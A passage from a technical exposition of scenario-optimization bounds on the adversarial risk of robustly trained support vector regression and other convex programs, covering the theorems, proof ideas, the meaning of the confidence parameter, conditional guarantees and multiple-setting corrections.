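| s | s/N | Bounds from the equation | Upper bound from the inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.014 | 0 to 0.055 | 0.128 |
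| 24 | 0.048 | 0.016 to 0.11 | 0.243 |
| 67 | 0.134 | 0.072 to 0.22 | 0.452 |

The inequality gives no useful lower bound in any of these rows because its right side is negative. The equation gives a positive lower bound whenever s exceeds ln(3/β), which means at least 11 points at β = 10⁻⁴.

As N grows, both bounds converge to s/N. For a fixed s, N appears only in the denominators, so the gap between each bound and s/N shrinks in proportion to 1/N. But s usually grows with the sample if a constant share of the regions stick out. When s is proportional to N, √(s+1)/N is proportional to 1/√N and the logarithm adds a factor of √ln N, so the gap shrinks at the rate √(ln N)/√N. This rate holds uniformly, even for the worst value of s from 0 to N. It is only slightly slower than the 1/√N rate at which an ordinary sample average approaches its true value.

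The difference between the two rates matters for planning how much data to collect. With 24 of 500 points counted, the interval is 0.094 wide. Campi and Garatti give an example without an adversary, also at β = 10⁻⁴, in which a similar share of points counted (105 of 2,000) and the interval ran from 0.032 to 0.08. That interval is about half as wide, with four times as much data.

### What the theorems guarantee

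Campi and colleagues prove two theorems for SVR. Both assume that the cases are independent and that, for any given input, the output has a probability density, so it takes any exact value with probability zero.

Theorem 1 covers training shifts that all belong to the attack, so that Â is contained in A. With s the adversarial complexity of the trained band,

P^N{ε_L(s) ≤ Risk_A ≤ ε_U(s)} ≥ 1 − β.

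P^N is the probability over the draw of the whole training set of N cases. Both the band and s depend on that draw, so the two ends of the interval and the risk between them vary from one training set to another. The inequality holds for any distribution of the cases. It also holds for any finite Â inside A, so even an ordinary band gets two-sided bounds on its risk under attack, as long as the attack includes the zero shift.

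Theorem 2 removes the condition that Â lies inside A, and keeps only the upper bound:

P^N{Risk_A ≤ ε_U(s)} ≥ 1 − β.

This covers a user who trains a band against strong perturbations and then evaluates it against weaker ones. As a corollary, setting A = {0} shows that the ordinary risk of a robustly trained band is at most ε_U(s), again with confidence 1 − β. Here s counts the points that lie outside the band or whose copies touch or leave it.

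The lower bound disappears because s no longer counts only the harm that the adversary can do. The proof shows that the two functions bracket the probability that a new case has a point of its region or one of its training copies outside the band. If Â lies inside A, the copies add nothing to the region, and this probability equals Risk_A. If Â reaches beyond A, some cases contribute only because of copies that the adversary cannot produce, so Risk_A may be lower by an amount that cannot be determined from s.

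An exaggerated version of the factory example shows how large the gap can be. If training uses copies 10 grams lighter and 10 grams heavier than each part, the same reasoning gives an interval from 39.5 to 60.6 grams, and four parts still count because their copies touch or leave it. The lower function still returns 0.087, but if nearly all parts weigh about 50 grams, the ordinary risk is practically zero. The upper bound of 0.840 still holds but is very conservative. In practice, a milder version of this problem can make the corollary's bound loose, so a robust band may appear to have a higher ordinary risk than it does.

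### Other convex training programs

Nothing in the count requires a band. Campi and colleagues extend both results to any training program of the form

minimise c(θ) + ρ Σ ξ_i

subject to f(θ, δ_i⁽ʲ⁾) ≤ ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0, for j = 1, …, M and i = 1, …, N.

Here δ_i is a training case, δ_i⁽ʲ⁾ is one of its M perturbed copies, and θ is whatever training sets, such as the parameters of a predictor or the settings of a controller. The cost c(θ) and the function f must both be convex in θ, f for every case. A positive value of f means θ fails on the case. In SVR, c(θ) is γ + τ‖w‖², and f is the case's vertical distance from the centre of the band, minus γ.

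The same definition of s applies. A training case counts toward s if f is positive somewhere in its adversarial region, or if f is zero or positive at one of its copies. Both the regions and the shifts that produce the copies may vary from case to case. If several solutions are equally good, the user needs a fixed convex rule for choosing among them. For SVR, Campi and colleagues take the smallest γ and then the offset b closest to zero.

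A more general condition replaces the one on the output's density: for every fixed θ, the probability that a new case has a copy at which f is exactly zero must be zero. Under this condition, Theorem 3 gives the two-sided bounds when every case's copies lie inside its region, and Theorem 4 gives the upper bound otherwise. The functions ε_L and ε_U are the same as for SVR.

One use outside regression is outlier detection. Support vector data description (SVDD) learns what members of a category look like by fitting a sphere around examples of them, and treats anything outside the sphere as foreign. With perturbed copies, it solves

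minimise γ + ρ Σ ξ_i

subject to ‖p_i⁽ʲ⁾ − c‖² − γ ≤ ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0.

Here p_i⁽ʲ⁾ is a perturbed copy of example i, c is the centre of the sphere, and γ is its squared radius. Campi and colleagues suggest fitting such a sphere to photographs of traffic warning signs, so that a driverless car can recognise a sign even if it has a sticker on it. The adversarial risk is the probability that a permitted alteration moves a new, genuine sign outside the sphere.

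The region check is simple when the sphere lies in the same space as the perturbations, because a ball of radius r around an example fits if the example's distance from the centre plus r is at most the sphere's radius. For an attack of size 0.3 and a sphere of radius 2, an example at distance 1.8 is added to the count because its ball extends outside the sphere, and one at distance 1.6 is not. If a kernel replaces the sphere with a curved surface, the check becomes as hard as it is for curved bands. Because all the training examples are warning signs, the bound limits how often the car misses a sign but not how often it mistakes something else for one.

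Classifiers need more care because a label takes only a few values, so exact ties are no longer improbable. If every training label is the same, a support vector machine returns a constant answer, which many different subsets of the data would also have produced. Campi and Garatti handled such cases in their work without an adversary, using an argument that lowers the confidence from 1 − β to 1 − 3β. Campi and colleagues expect the same argument to work under attack, but they leave the proof for later.

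### From the data to the interval

Rounding complicates the count because solvers return numbers of limited precision, so a copy that should lie exactly on the border may appear slightly to one side of it. Wooding and colleagues use the solver's dual values, which measure how strongly each constraint holds the solution in place, and initially keep every constraint whose dual value exceeds 10⁻⁸ in size. Some solvers give small dual values to constraints that play no role, so the program re-solves the problem with each kept constraint removed in turn and drops those whose removal doesn't change the solution.

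If it is unclear whether a point touches the border, the user can count it in s for the upper bound and leave it out for the lower bound. Both bounds increase with s, so this can only widen the interval. Counting every doubtful point in both bounds could make the lower bound too high.

The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Collect N independent cases and choose the adversarial region A.
2. Choose the training shifts Â, the penalties τ and ρ, and the confidence parameter β. To compare h combinations of settings and have all the bounds hold at once, use β/h for each. (Wooding and colleagues' example compares four combinations at β = 0.1 each, which leaves an overall confidence of only 60%.)
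3. Solve the training program with the perturbed copies, applying the tie-breaking rule if necessary. This fixes w, b and γ.
4. For each training point, check whether its whole adversarial region lies inside the band, and count the point if it does not.
5. For each point not yet counted, check its M copies, and count the point if any copy lies on the border or outside the band. The total from this step and the previous one is s.
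6. Solve the equation for ε_L(s) and ε_U(s) by bisection. Campi and Garatti supply MATLAB code for this, and *Scen-Opt* has a Python version. *Scen-Opt* itself counts only for the case without an adversary, but its routine for the bounds needs nothing except the count, N and β, so it works with an adversarial count too.
7. If Â lies inside A, report that the adversarial risk is between ε_L(s) and ε_U(s) with confidence 1 − β. If it does not, report only the upper bound.

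## Why the count brackets the risk

Training data can reveal something about new cases because one can set any training point aside and treat it as new. A rule simple enough to solve exactly shows how the count uses this. The rule sees N values and predicts that new values will not exceed M, the largest of them. An adversary may add up to r to a new value x, so the prediction fails adversarially when x + r > M. (The rule is one of the convex programs covered by the theorems: minimise θ + ρ Σ ξ_i subject to x_i − θ ≤ ξ_i, with ρ above 1.)

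Training uses only the clean values, so the count s is the number of training values within r of M. This count always includes the largest value.

Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with N = 100 and r = 0.05. The adversarial risk is the probability that a new value lies above M − r, which is 1 − M + r. The largest of 100 such values is 100/101 on average, so the mean adversarial risk is

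1/101 + 0.05 ≈ 0.0599.

In a sample of 101 values, the largest value, M, adds 1 to the count. Each of the other 100 is spread evenly between 0 and M, so it lies within 0.05 of M with probability 0.05/M. The average of 1/M is 101/100, so these values add 100 × 0.05 × 1.01 = 5.05 on average. The mean count is therefore 6.05, and 6.05/101 is again 0.0599.

The two numbers also agree for other distributions. If the values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, large values are sparse and few lie close to the maximum. The mean count in a sample of 101 is about 1.05, and the mean adversarial risk after 100 values is 1.05/101, or about 0.0104. The adversary is the same as before, but the risk is almost six times lower, and the count is lower too.

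### Setting one point aside

The agreement comes from symmetry. Suppose we set aside one of 101 values at random, train on the other 100, and test the prediction on the value we set aside. If that value is not the largest, the other 100 still have the maximum M, so it fails exactly when it lies within r of M. If it is the largest, it always fails. Either way, a value fails this test exactly when it counts towards s in the full sample of 101.

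The probability of a failure is therefore the mean count divided by 101. It is also the mean adversarial risk after training on 100 values, because the value set aside is a new case for a predictor trained on the other 100.

The argument extends far beyond this rule. Call a training point a support element if removing it changes the result of training. Then

mean risk after N points = (mean number of support elements among N + 1 points) / (N + 1).

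This identity follows in a few steps from two lemmas that Campi and colleagues prove. It requires that the predictor trained on the other points fail on a point exactly when that point is a support element. For the factory's interval from the lightest to the heaviest of nine parts, the identity gives the familiar 2/10, because two of any ten parts are support elements.

*Learning by Compression* (Garatti and Campi, 2026) gives a more extreme case. A predictor trained on points drawn from a circle predicts that new points will fall inside the convex hull of the training points, the smallest convex region that contains them. Every training point is a corner of the hull and therefore a support element, so the identity gives a risk of 1. This is correct, because a new point on the circle always falls outside the hull. The empirical risk is still zero for any N, because the hull contains all the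 training points.

The empirical risk can also be misleading in less extreme cases. For points spread evenly through a four-dimensional ball, the mean number of corners grows in proportion to N^0.6, so the risk shrinks only in proportion to N^−0.4. A user who relied on the empirical risk of zero would have to add a margin that shrinks more slowly than the usual 1/√N.

### Three properties of the training rule

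The identity concerns averages over training sets, while a user has only one. An average risk of 0.06 is compatible with a risk of 0 on half the training sets and 0.12 on the other half. To get from averages to a statement with high confidence, Campi and colleagues use a theorem from the 2019 paper by Garatti and Campi. It applies to any rule that turns a sample of any size into a decision, provided the rule has three properties:

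- **Permutation invariance.** The order of the points does not affect the decision.
- **Stability in the case of confirmation.** If the decision violates none of the new points, adding them leaves it unchanged.
- **Responsiveness to contradiction.** If the decision violates at least one of the new points, adding them changes it.

Here a band violates a case if any part of the case's adversarial region, or any of the case's training copies, lies outside the band. Stability and responsiveness together mean that a new point changes the decision exactly when the decision violates that point, as the identity requires.

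SVR is stable because new points only add constraints and penalties to its optimization program. If the old band contains all the new copies, the old solution satisfies the new constraints with no extra penalty. Any better solution to the larger program would also have been better for the smaller one, so the old solution is still optimal, and the tie-breaking rule still selects it.

This argument also explains why the definition of a violation includes the training copies, even when no adversary could produce them. When the factory trained on copies 0.15 grams lighter and heavier than each part, the interval's upper end was 50.75 grams. A tenth part weighing 50.68 grams fits inside, but adding it to the training set moves the upper end to 50.83 grams, the weight of its heavier copy. If the definition left out the copies, this part would change the interval without counting as a violation.

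### Pairing the band with a list

Checking only whether the trained parameters change would miss some contradictions. In the largest-value example, suppose the maximum M is 0.99 and a new value of 0.97 arrives. An adversary could raise the new value to 1.02, so 0.97 is an adversarial failure. But adding 0.97 to the training set leaves M at 0.99.

Ignoring this problem would give the wrong risk. If the decision consists of M alone, the only support element is the largest value. The identity then gives 1/101, which is the ordinary risk without the 0.05 due to the adversary.

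Campi and colleagues solve the problem by enlarging the decision to a pair (θ, L), where θ holds the trained parameters and L lists the training points that the band violates. When 0.97 is added to the training set, M stays the same but L gains an entry, so the pair changes. In general, a violated new point either changes θ or leaves θ unchanged and is added to L. L records repeated points separately, because otherwise a second copy of a violated point would not change L.

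The list does not affect predictions. Whether the pair violates a new case depends only on θ, so the pair has the same probability of violation as the band itself. The list exists only to make the proof work, so the user just has to count its entries.

Garatti and Campi had already used such a list for programs that may leave training points outside at a penalty. Their list contained the points whose constraints the solution violated. The 2025 version also includes points that satisfy every training constraint but could fail under attack, such as the value 0.97.

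### Support elements are the counted points

The theorem uses the number of support elements, which a user could find by removing each point in turn and retraining. With 500 points, that would mean 500 more training runs. Campi and colleagues show that one run is enough because, with probability 1, the support elements of the pair (θ, L) are the points counted in s.

The first case is a point whose whole region lies inside the band and whose copies all lie strictly inside. None of its constraints is tight, so removing them from a convex program cannot change the solution. In a non-convex program, removing them could change it by making a better solution available far away. The point was not on the list either, so removing the point leaves the pair unchanged, and the point is not a support element.

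A point is always a support element if part of its region or one of its copies lies outside the band, because removing the point either changes θ or, if θ stays the same, shortens the list by an entry.

The remaining points have a copy exactly on the border and none outside. Suppose that removing such a point did not change the band. Then the other N − 1 points would determine the band, and the removed point, which is independent of them, would have a copy exactly on the band's border. For any fixed band this has probability zero, because the output has a density and the point has only finitely many copies. So, with probability 1, every point of this kind is a support element.

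The theorem also requires non-degeneracy, meaning that the support elements alone reproduce the decision with probability 1. They do so here because all the other points satisfy their constraints strictly, so removing them all together does not move the band or shorten the list. Exact ties can break this condition. If two training values share the maximum, removing either one leaves the decision unchanged, but removing both changes it.

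### Why risk and count stay close together

Theorem 2 of Garatti and Campi gives the same two-sided guarantee for any rule with these properties, with the decision's probability of violating a new case in place of the adversarial risk and its number of support elements in place of the count. The theorem describes the joint distribution of these two quantities, and its proof relies on comparing how likely the same combination of them is at different sample sizes.

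Let F_k(v) be the probability that, in a sample of only k points, all k are support elements and the risk is at most v. This function depends on the unknown data distribution. Now take a larger sample of m points. For the first k points to be its support elements, those k points must all be support elements when taken alone, and the decision they produce must violate none of the other m − k points. If that decision has risk v, each further point leaves it unchanged with probability 1 − v. There are C(m,k) equally likely choices for which k points are the support elements, so the probability of a count of k together with a risk close to v is

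C(m,k) (1 − v)^(m−k) dF_k(v),

where dF_k(v) is the probability that F_k assigns to risks close to v. The function F_k is unknown, but it is the same for every m. It therefore cancels when one compares two sample sizes, and the ratio of the two probabilities is known exactly.

Suppose that 500 training points give a count of 24 together with a risk of 0.15 or more with probability p. With 160 points, the same combination would have a probability of at least

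[C(160,24) / C(500,24)] × 0.85^(−340) × p ≈ 3.8 × 10¹¹ p.

No probability exceeds 1, so p is below 3 × 10⁻¹². The sample size of 160 works well because, at a risk of 0.15, the expected count is 160 × 0.15 = 24. At the same risk, a count of 24 would be far too low for 500 points.

Larger samples rule out risks that are too low. A count of 24 with a risk of 0.01 or less is at least 120 million times as likely with 2,000 points as with 500. For any given count, then, almost all the probability has to lie at risks fairly close to k/N. (This limits how often count and risk occur in a bad combination, which differs from the chance of a high risk given that the count was 24.)

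The proof has to cover every count at once, so the equation for the bounds compares N with up to N smaller sample sizes, each weighted β/2N, and 3N larger ones, each weighted β/6N. If a risk v lies outside the interval from ε_L(k) to ε_U(k), the equation's right side at t = 1 − v is at least as large as its left side.

Multiply both sides by dF_k and add up over all counts and all risks outside their intervals. The left side becomes the probability that the bounds are false. On the right, the terms for any one sample size are probabilities of combinations that cannot occur together, so they add up to at most 1. Hence

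P{the bounds are false} ≤ N × β/2N + 3N × β/6N = β.

Garatti and Campi reach this result by looking for the functions F_k that would make the bounds fail most often, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1 at every sample size. This search is a linear program with infinitely many unknowns. The weights in the equation are a feasible solution to its dual, a companion program whose feasible solutions each give an upper limit on the answer to the original. The proof works with any number of larger sample sizes, and Garatti and Campi chose 3N because it gives satisfactory bounds in most cases.

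### How much a better proof could gain

Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, give a shorter proof of the one-sided version, using only elementary counting. Their result applies to any rule that selects some data points and keeps the same selection when unselected points are removed. They show that if the risk exceeds ε, each added point leaves the selection unchanged with probability at most 1 − ε, and then compare N with the smaller sample sizes.

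In their 2023 paper, Campi and Garatti keep only the upper bound for rules that have just this property. They recover the lower bound by adding conditions, one of which excludes distributions that put positive probability on any single point.

Paccagnan and Tirlea also prove that the one-sided bound is the best possible without further assumptions about the rule. They construct a rule for which the bound fails as often as β allows. The data are N numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The rule goes through them in increasing order, keeping each number that is below the current threshold and stopping at the first that is not. After the rule has kept k numbers, the threshold is just above the upper bound for a count of k. If the rule stops there, a new number changes the selection whenever it falls below that threshold, so the probability of a change is slightly above the bound.

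The bound is therefore false every time the rule stops early, and the probability of stopping early approaches β as the thresholds approach the bounds. Paccagnan and Tirlea simulated a billion data sets with N = 10 and β = 0.05. The rule stopped early on about 5% of them and kept all ten numbers on the rest. SVR is very different from this rule, so a proof that used more of SVR's structure might still give a narrower interval.

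It is also possible to lower the bound for some counts by raising it for others. For a single chosen count, Garatti and Campi show in their 2026 paper that the lowest bound this method can give comes from comparing N with just one other sample size. They then put the whole weight β on the size N − √N, rounded to a whole number. With that choice, the upper bound exceeds k/N by at most

max{1, 2 ln(1/β)} / √N

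for every k. The factor √ln N in the earlier rate disappears, so asymptotically the risk of a trained predictor is no harder to bound than the probability of a fixed event. They also show that the term k/N has to stay: at any confidence above one half, a valid upper bound cannot be lower than k/N.

The faster rate helps little at moderate sample sizes. For a count of 24 out of 500 at β = 10⁻⁴, the new formula gives an upper bound of 0.37, while the original equation gives 0.11.

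### The older bound from the number of variables

The early results of the scenario approach relied on d, the number of variables that the optimisation sets, instead of the count. Calafiore and Campi (2004), in *Uncertain convex programs*, showed that when a convex program must satisfy every training constraint, at most d of the points can be support elements. In 2008, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that the risk V of such a program satisfies

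P^N{V > ε} ≤ Σ C(N,i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i),

where i runs from 0 to d − 1. The right side is the probability of fewer than d failures in N independent trials that each fail with probability ε. It is also the upper tail of a Beta distribution with parameters d and N − d + 1, so this result is often called the Beta bound.

The comparison of sample sizes explains where the Beta distribution comes from. Suppose the number of support elements is always exactly d once the sample has at least d points. Then only F_d matters, and its probabilities must add up to 1 at every sample size. Only F_d(v) = v^d satisfies this, so the risk follows the Beta distribution exactly, whatever distribution produced the data. Campi and Garatti call such problems fully supported, and for them the inequality becomes an equality. The factory's interval is fully supported, with d = 2.

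Many practical problems have far fewer support elements than variables. With N = 1,000, d = 400 and β = 0.001, the Beta bound limits the risk to 0.448 for every training set. The bound ε_U is 0.146 if only 100 points are support elements, but rises to 0.471, slightly worse than the Beta bound, at the maximum of 400. The value at 400 can't be improved much, because if a problem always has 400 support elements, its risk will exceed any bound below 0.448 with probability greater than β.

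Garatti and Campi illustrate the contrast with a 400-dimensional version of the largest-value rule. They draw 1,000 points and find the largest value of each coordinate. One extreme point can have the largest value in many coordinates, so the count can be well below 400. They repeat this 100,000 times for each of two distributions. In the first, each point has a single random amount between 0 and 5 added to all its coordinates, while in the second only about 1% of the points are shifted this way.

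The risk was distributed quite differently in the two cases, so no single distribution of the risk alone could have described both tightly. But when Garatti and Campi plotted risk against count, the results from both cases clustered in the region their theorem gives, so the count accounted for much of the difference between the two problems.

For SVR, the number of variables is an even poorer guide to the risk. The penalised program has a variable ξ_i for every training point, so it has more variables than points and the Beta bound is trivially 1. A kernel can also make the number of slopes infinite.

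The Beta bound also fails to cover attacks that training ignored. In the largest-value example, d is 1, and with N = 100 and β = 0.01 the bound limits the ordinary risk to 0.045. The adversarial risk for r = 0.05 is always above 0.05, so the Beta bound would be wrong for it on every training set. The count reflects the attack. When the count is 6, close to its average, the equation gives an interval from 0.006 to 0.18, which contains the true adversarial risk of about 0.06.

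## What the confidence parameter means

The guarantee contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The adversarial risk is the probability that a new case will fail once the band has been trained. The confidence parameter β limits the probability, over random draws of the training set, that the procedure produces an interval that doesn't contain that risk. Suppose a user with 500 cases chooses β = 10⁻⁴ and finds a count of 24. The interval then puts the risk at no more than 0.11, and the procedure produces a false interval with probability at most 10⁻⁴.

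### Ten thousand engineers

Suppose 10,000 engineers each collect 500 cases from the same source. Each trains a band on those cases, counts the relevant points and reports an interval at β = 10⁻⁴. The bands, risks, counts and intervals vary between engineers. On average, at most one interval fails to contain the risk of its own band. Campi and colleagues call the training set behind such an interval "poor", but the engineer who collected it has no way to know that it is poor.

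Garatti and Campi ran their 400-dimensional problem 100,000 times per distribution with β set to 0.001, so the theorem allows an average of at most 100 false intervals per distribution.

One common misreading takes β for the failure rate of the predictor. With β = 10⁻⁶ and an upper bound of 0.039, a user who makes a million predictions should be prepared for about 39,000 failures, not one. (Making a million predictions with the same band doesn't use up any confidence, because the risk is the long-run share of failures over all future cases.)

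It is also a mistake to read 1 − β as the probability that this particular predictor is safe. The simplest example uses a held-out test set. Suppose a supplier offers 10,000 predictors, of which 9,999 have a risk of 0.02 and one has a risk of zero. A buyer tests each on 500 new cases and accepts those that never fail. The held-out formula gives an accepted predictor a risk of at most 0.018 with 99.99% confidence.

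A bad predictor passes this test with probability 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is below 10⁻⁴. But there are 9,999 bad predictors, so on average 0.41 of them pass, along with the single good one. Over many such batches, about 29% of the accepted predictors are bad. This share depends on the mix of good and bad predictors the supplier sells as well as on the test, while the 99.99% confidence depends only on the test.

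Even specialists can misstate the confidence parameter. Garatti and Campi (2019) write at one point that the probability of making a wrong statement is 1 − β, but by their theorem it is at most β.

### How cheap confidence is

The bounds depend on the logarithm of β, so a user can make β extremely small without loosening them much. The table shows the upper bound for a count of 10 in 1,000 training points, from both the explicit inequality and the equation.

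| β | Upper bound from the inequality | Upper bound from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.071 | 0.030 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.085 | 0.039 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.098 | 0.048 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.109 | 0.056 |

Lowering the allowed probability of a false interval from one in a thousand to one in a trillion makes the bound from the equation almost twice as large. At one in a trillion, a false interval is much more likely to come from dependent data or a programming error than from an unlucky draw.

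Reducing β weakens the lower bound more than the upper bound. With 1,000 training points, the lower bound stays at zero until the count reaches 13 at β = 10⁻⁶, or 23 at β = 10⁻¹². A larger β therefore suits a user who mainly wants to show that a band is vulnerable.

### Why the count cannot vouch for one training set

The theorem's β covers all training sets together, whatever their counts. A user who has just found a count of 10 would rather know what fraction of the training sets with that count have a risk above the bound, and β does not limit that fraction. Garatti and Campi prove in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization* (2023) that no useful guarantee of this kind can hold for every data distribution.

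The example is a small geometric problem. Each data point is the region of the plane above a V-shaped or U-shaped curve, and the task is to find the lowest point that lies in all N regions. A region is V-shaped with probability 1 − q and U-shaped with probability q. The tips of the V's are scattered along a horizontal line and the tips of the U's along a vertical line, and all the V's lie above the U's.

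If the sample contains at least two V's, the solution lies where the arms of the leftmost and rightmost V's cross. These two V's determine it, so the count is 2. The count is 1 only in two situations:

- All N regions are U-shaped, and the highest U determines the solution, which lies below every V.
- Exactly one region is V-shaped, and the solution sits at its tip, outside practically every other V.

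Either way, practically every new V-shaped region excludes the solution, so the risk is at least 1 − q.

With q = 0.1 and N = 20, a count of 1 therefore means a risk of at least 0.9. If a user put this count into the older Beta bound in place of the number of variables, the result would be 98.8% confidence that the risk is at most 0.2, when the true probability, given a count of 1, is zero. At β = 10⁻⁴, the newer equation gives an upper bound of about 0.54, which is also false every time the count is 1. As q approaches zero, the risk when the count is 1 approaches 1, so no bound below 1 can be valid for every distribution once the count is known.

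The theorem survives because a count of 1 almost never happens. Its probability is

0.1²⁰ + 20 × 0.1¹⁹ × 0.9 = 1.81 × 10⁻¹⁸.

In practically every other sample the count is 2, and the average risk is about 2/21, or 0.095.

Calafiore extends the impossibility to every count from 1 to N. For any such count and any risk level below 1, some rule sometimes returns that count, and its risk exceeds that level whenever it does. The construction is contrived, since the rule accepts every case unless all the training points fall in one tiny interval. The rule also lacks the stability that the two-sided theorem requires, so the V's and U's are the more troubling example for users of convex programs.

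A count can also mislead in quite ordinary problems, though less badly. In another of Calafiore's examples, each of 20 points has two independent coordinates, and the rule predicts that a new point will not exceed the largest value seen in either. The count is 1 if the same point has both largest values, which happens with probability 1/20, and 2 otherwise. The average risk is 0.093 for both counts, although one might expect 1/21, or 0.048, for a count of 1. The averages are equal because whether one point has both largest values is independent of how large those values are.

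Calafiore also derives the exact distribution of the risk given the count. That distribution depends on how the probability of the count changes as the sample grows, and a single training set is not enough to determine this.

### What a guarantee for the method is worth

Garatti and Campi reply that a conditional claim is for assessing the solution in hand, while an unconditional claim is for assessing the method that turns data into solutions, which users need to do when comparing algorithms or choosing their settings.

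This is a reasonable defence, but it has a limit that matters for certification. Suppose an agency computes intervals for thousands of bands and approves only those with a low upper bound. On average, at most a share β of all the intervals are false, but the share among approved bands can be larger. If one band in 100 qualifies, it can be as large as 100β. In general,

P{interval false | count = k} ≤ β / P{count = k},

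and the same holds for any other event in place of "count = k".

Among training sets that share the same count, the interval can be false more often than β, but choosing a very small β largely offsets this and widens the interval only slightly. With β = 10⁻¹², even if a count occurs in only one training set in a million, the interval is false for at most one in a million of the training sets with that count. Nobody can rule out from the data alone that the observed count was rarer still, in which case the bound would be weaker.

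### A prior on the count

The remedy that Garatti and Campi propose is to add a small amount of prior belief. Let p_h be the probability of a count of h under the true, unknown distribution. The user describes in advance which values of p_h seem plausible. Let b_h(ε) be a limit, valid for every distribution, on the probability that the count is h and the risk exceeds ε in the same sample. Then

P{risk > ε | count = h} ≤ E[min{p_h, b_h(ε)}] / E[p_h],

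where E averages over the user's prior. A simple choice for b_h(ε) is C(N,h)(1 − ε)^(N−h), or 1 if that is smaller. It holds because some group of h points must determine the solution while the other N − h all cause no trouble.

A prior distorts the result much only if it makes the observed count almost impossible. Garatti and Campi return to the V's and U's with N = 20 and suppose that q is either 0.1 or 1. They give q = 1, where all regions are U-shaped and the count is always 1, a prior probability of only one in ten million. After a count of 1, q = 1 is still more than ten billion times as likely as q = 0.1. The formula then gives a probability of at least 97.7% that the risk is below 0.3, which is practically the same answer as if q = 1 had been certain from the start. But if the prior rules out q = 1, the formula gives no assurance that the risk is below 0.9.

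Their other examples use a flat prior, which treats all possible counts alike:

- With 50 points, 10 variables and a count of 4, the risk is below about 0.23 with high probability. A second prior that strongly favoured a count of 4 changed this only slightly.
- With 2,500 points, 10 variables and a count of 10, the risk is at most 0.01 with a probability of at least 99.8%. With 1,000 variables this guaranteed probability drops to 6%, because a flat prior over 1,001 possible counts makes each of them rare. Raising the limit on the risk from 0.01 to 0.015 brings it back up to 99.9%.

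Garatti and Campi also tested the method on 68,040 real images, each described by 25 numerical features. They fitted the smallest box around 500 randomly chosen images and found 13 of them on its boundary. With a flat prior, the formula assigned high probability to less than 7% of new images falling outside the box. They then repeated the fit 10,000 times, kept the runs with 13 images on the boundary, and measured the risk on the remaining images. The results agreed with the formula. The unconditional upper bound for this count at β = 10⁻⁴ is 7.5%, so the two approaches give similar bounds here.

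The same reasoning applies to the adversarial count. In the comparison of sample sizes, the joint probability of a count of 24 and a risk of 0.15 or more was below 3 × 10⁻¹² for 500 training points. A flat prior over the counts from 0 to 500 gives a count of 24 a probability of 1/501. The probability of a risk of 0.15 or more given a count of 24 is the first probability divided by the second, which is below 1.5 × 10⁻⁹.

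Garatti and Campi suggest basing the prior on past experience with similar problems, or using a flat prior if there is none. They acknowledge that how to justify a prior is an unsettled philosophical question, but say that in practice people with quite different priors will usually reach similar conclusions.

### Conformal and Bayesian statements

Split conformal prediction sets the width of its intervals with a calibration set, a group of cases held back from training. It gives each calibration case a score, such as the size of the prediction error, and uses one of the largest scores as the half-width. If there are 99 calibration cases and the half-width is the fifth-largest score, a new case falls outside the interval with probability 5/100.

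That 5% is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases, so it combines the two probabilities that Theorem 1 keeps separate. The risk for a particular calibration set may be higher or lower. Under the Beta distribution that Calafiore gives for this risk, it exceeds 0.10 for about one calibration set in 40. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) presents both the average guarantee and a stricter one, which limits the risk for the particular calibration set used, with a stated confidence. The stricter guarantee has the same structure as Theorem 1 but requires some extra width. To be 99% sure that the risk is at most 0.05, the user in the example would have to take the largest of the 99 scores, for which the average risk is 0.01.

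In split conformal prediction, the user chooses in advance which score to use, so the count is the same for every calibration set. Conditioning on the count therefore changes nothing, and the problem of the V's and U's does not arise.

*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) matches a conformal and a scenario procedure so that their bounds have identical parameters. It then describes the scenario bound as limiting the error "given the observed dataset". This is right in the sense that the user calculates the bound from the data, but the confidence of 1 − β does not apply to that particular data set.

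A Bayesian posterior does apply to the particular data set. The user starts with a prior over the distributions that might have produced the data, updates it on the 500 observed cases, and obtains a probability that this band's risk exceeds, say, 0.05. Most users probably want this kind of statement. The 29% in the supplier example is such a probability, and the buyer could calculate it only by knowing what the supplier sells.

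For the images, a full prior would have to be a distribution over distributions in 25 dimensions, which Garatti and Campi consider very hard to specify. If the prior is badly wrong, a statement with a posterior probability of 99% can be false for far more than 1% of training sets. As a compromise, they condition only on the count instead of the whole data set, which requires a prior only for the count.

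### Trying several predictors or attacks

Users usually compute several intervals, trying different values of ρ, sets of training shifts and attacks, and then choose among them. By the union bound, if each of h intervals is false with probability at most β, the probability that at least one is false is at most hβ. This holds even if the intervals are dependent, which is essential here because they all come from the same training set.

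The correction is necessary because a user who picks the band with the lowest upper bound is more likely to pick one whose bound is too low.

Campi and colleagues apply the union bound to a related problem, where new cases come from a slightly different distribution than the training data. Their bound depends on the radius of an adversarial ball, which the user may choose freely. They try 30 radii, set β to 10⁻³/30 for each, and report the best result with an overall confidence of 99.9%.

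Even a long list of settings raises the upper bound only a little. For a count of 10 in 1,000 points and an overall β of 10⁻⁶, choosing among 1,000 settings means using 10⁻⁹ for each, which raises the bound from 0.039 to 0.048. But h must include every setting the search could have selected. If a program searches a grid of 1,000 settings and uses early results to choose which to try next, h is 1,000, even if it trains only 30 bands.

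A user who does not know how many settings they will try can fix an ordered list of settings in advance and assign them the values β/2, β/4, β/8 and so on, which add up to at most β. With an overall β of 10⁻⁶, the twentieth setting gets about 10⁻¹², and its upper bound for a count of 10 is 0.056.

*Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (Garatti, Manieri and colleagues, 2026) bounds several risks jointly and gets much tighter results than bounding each separately. However, it assumes an independent data set for each risk, so its method does not replace the union bound for several attacks evaluated on one training set.

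### Choosing the attack after seeing the bounds

Campi and colleagues suggest plotting the bounds against attack strength, but mention no correction to β for a user who also reads the strongest tolerable attack off the plot. Theorem 1 applies to a region chosen before the data arrive, whereas a strength read off the plot depends on the data. The proof needs a fixed region because the region defines what counts as a violation, and that definition must be the same for every training set.

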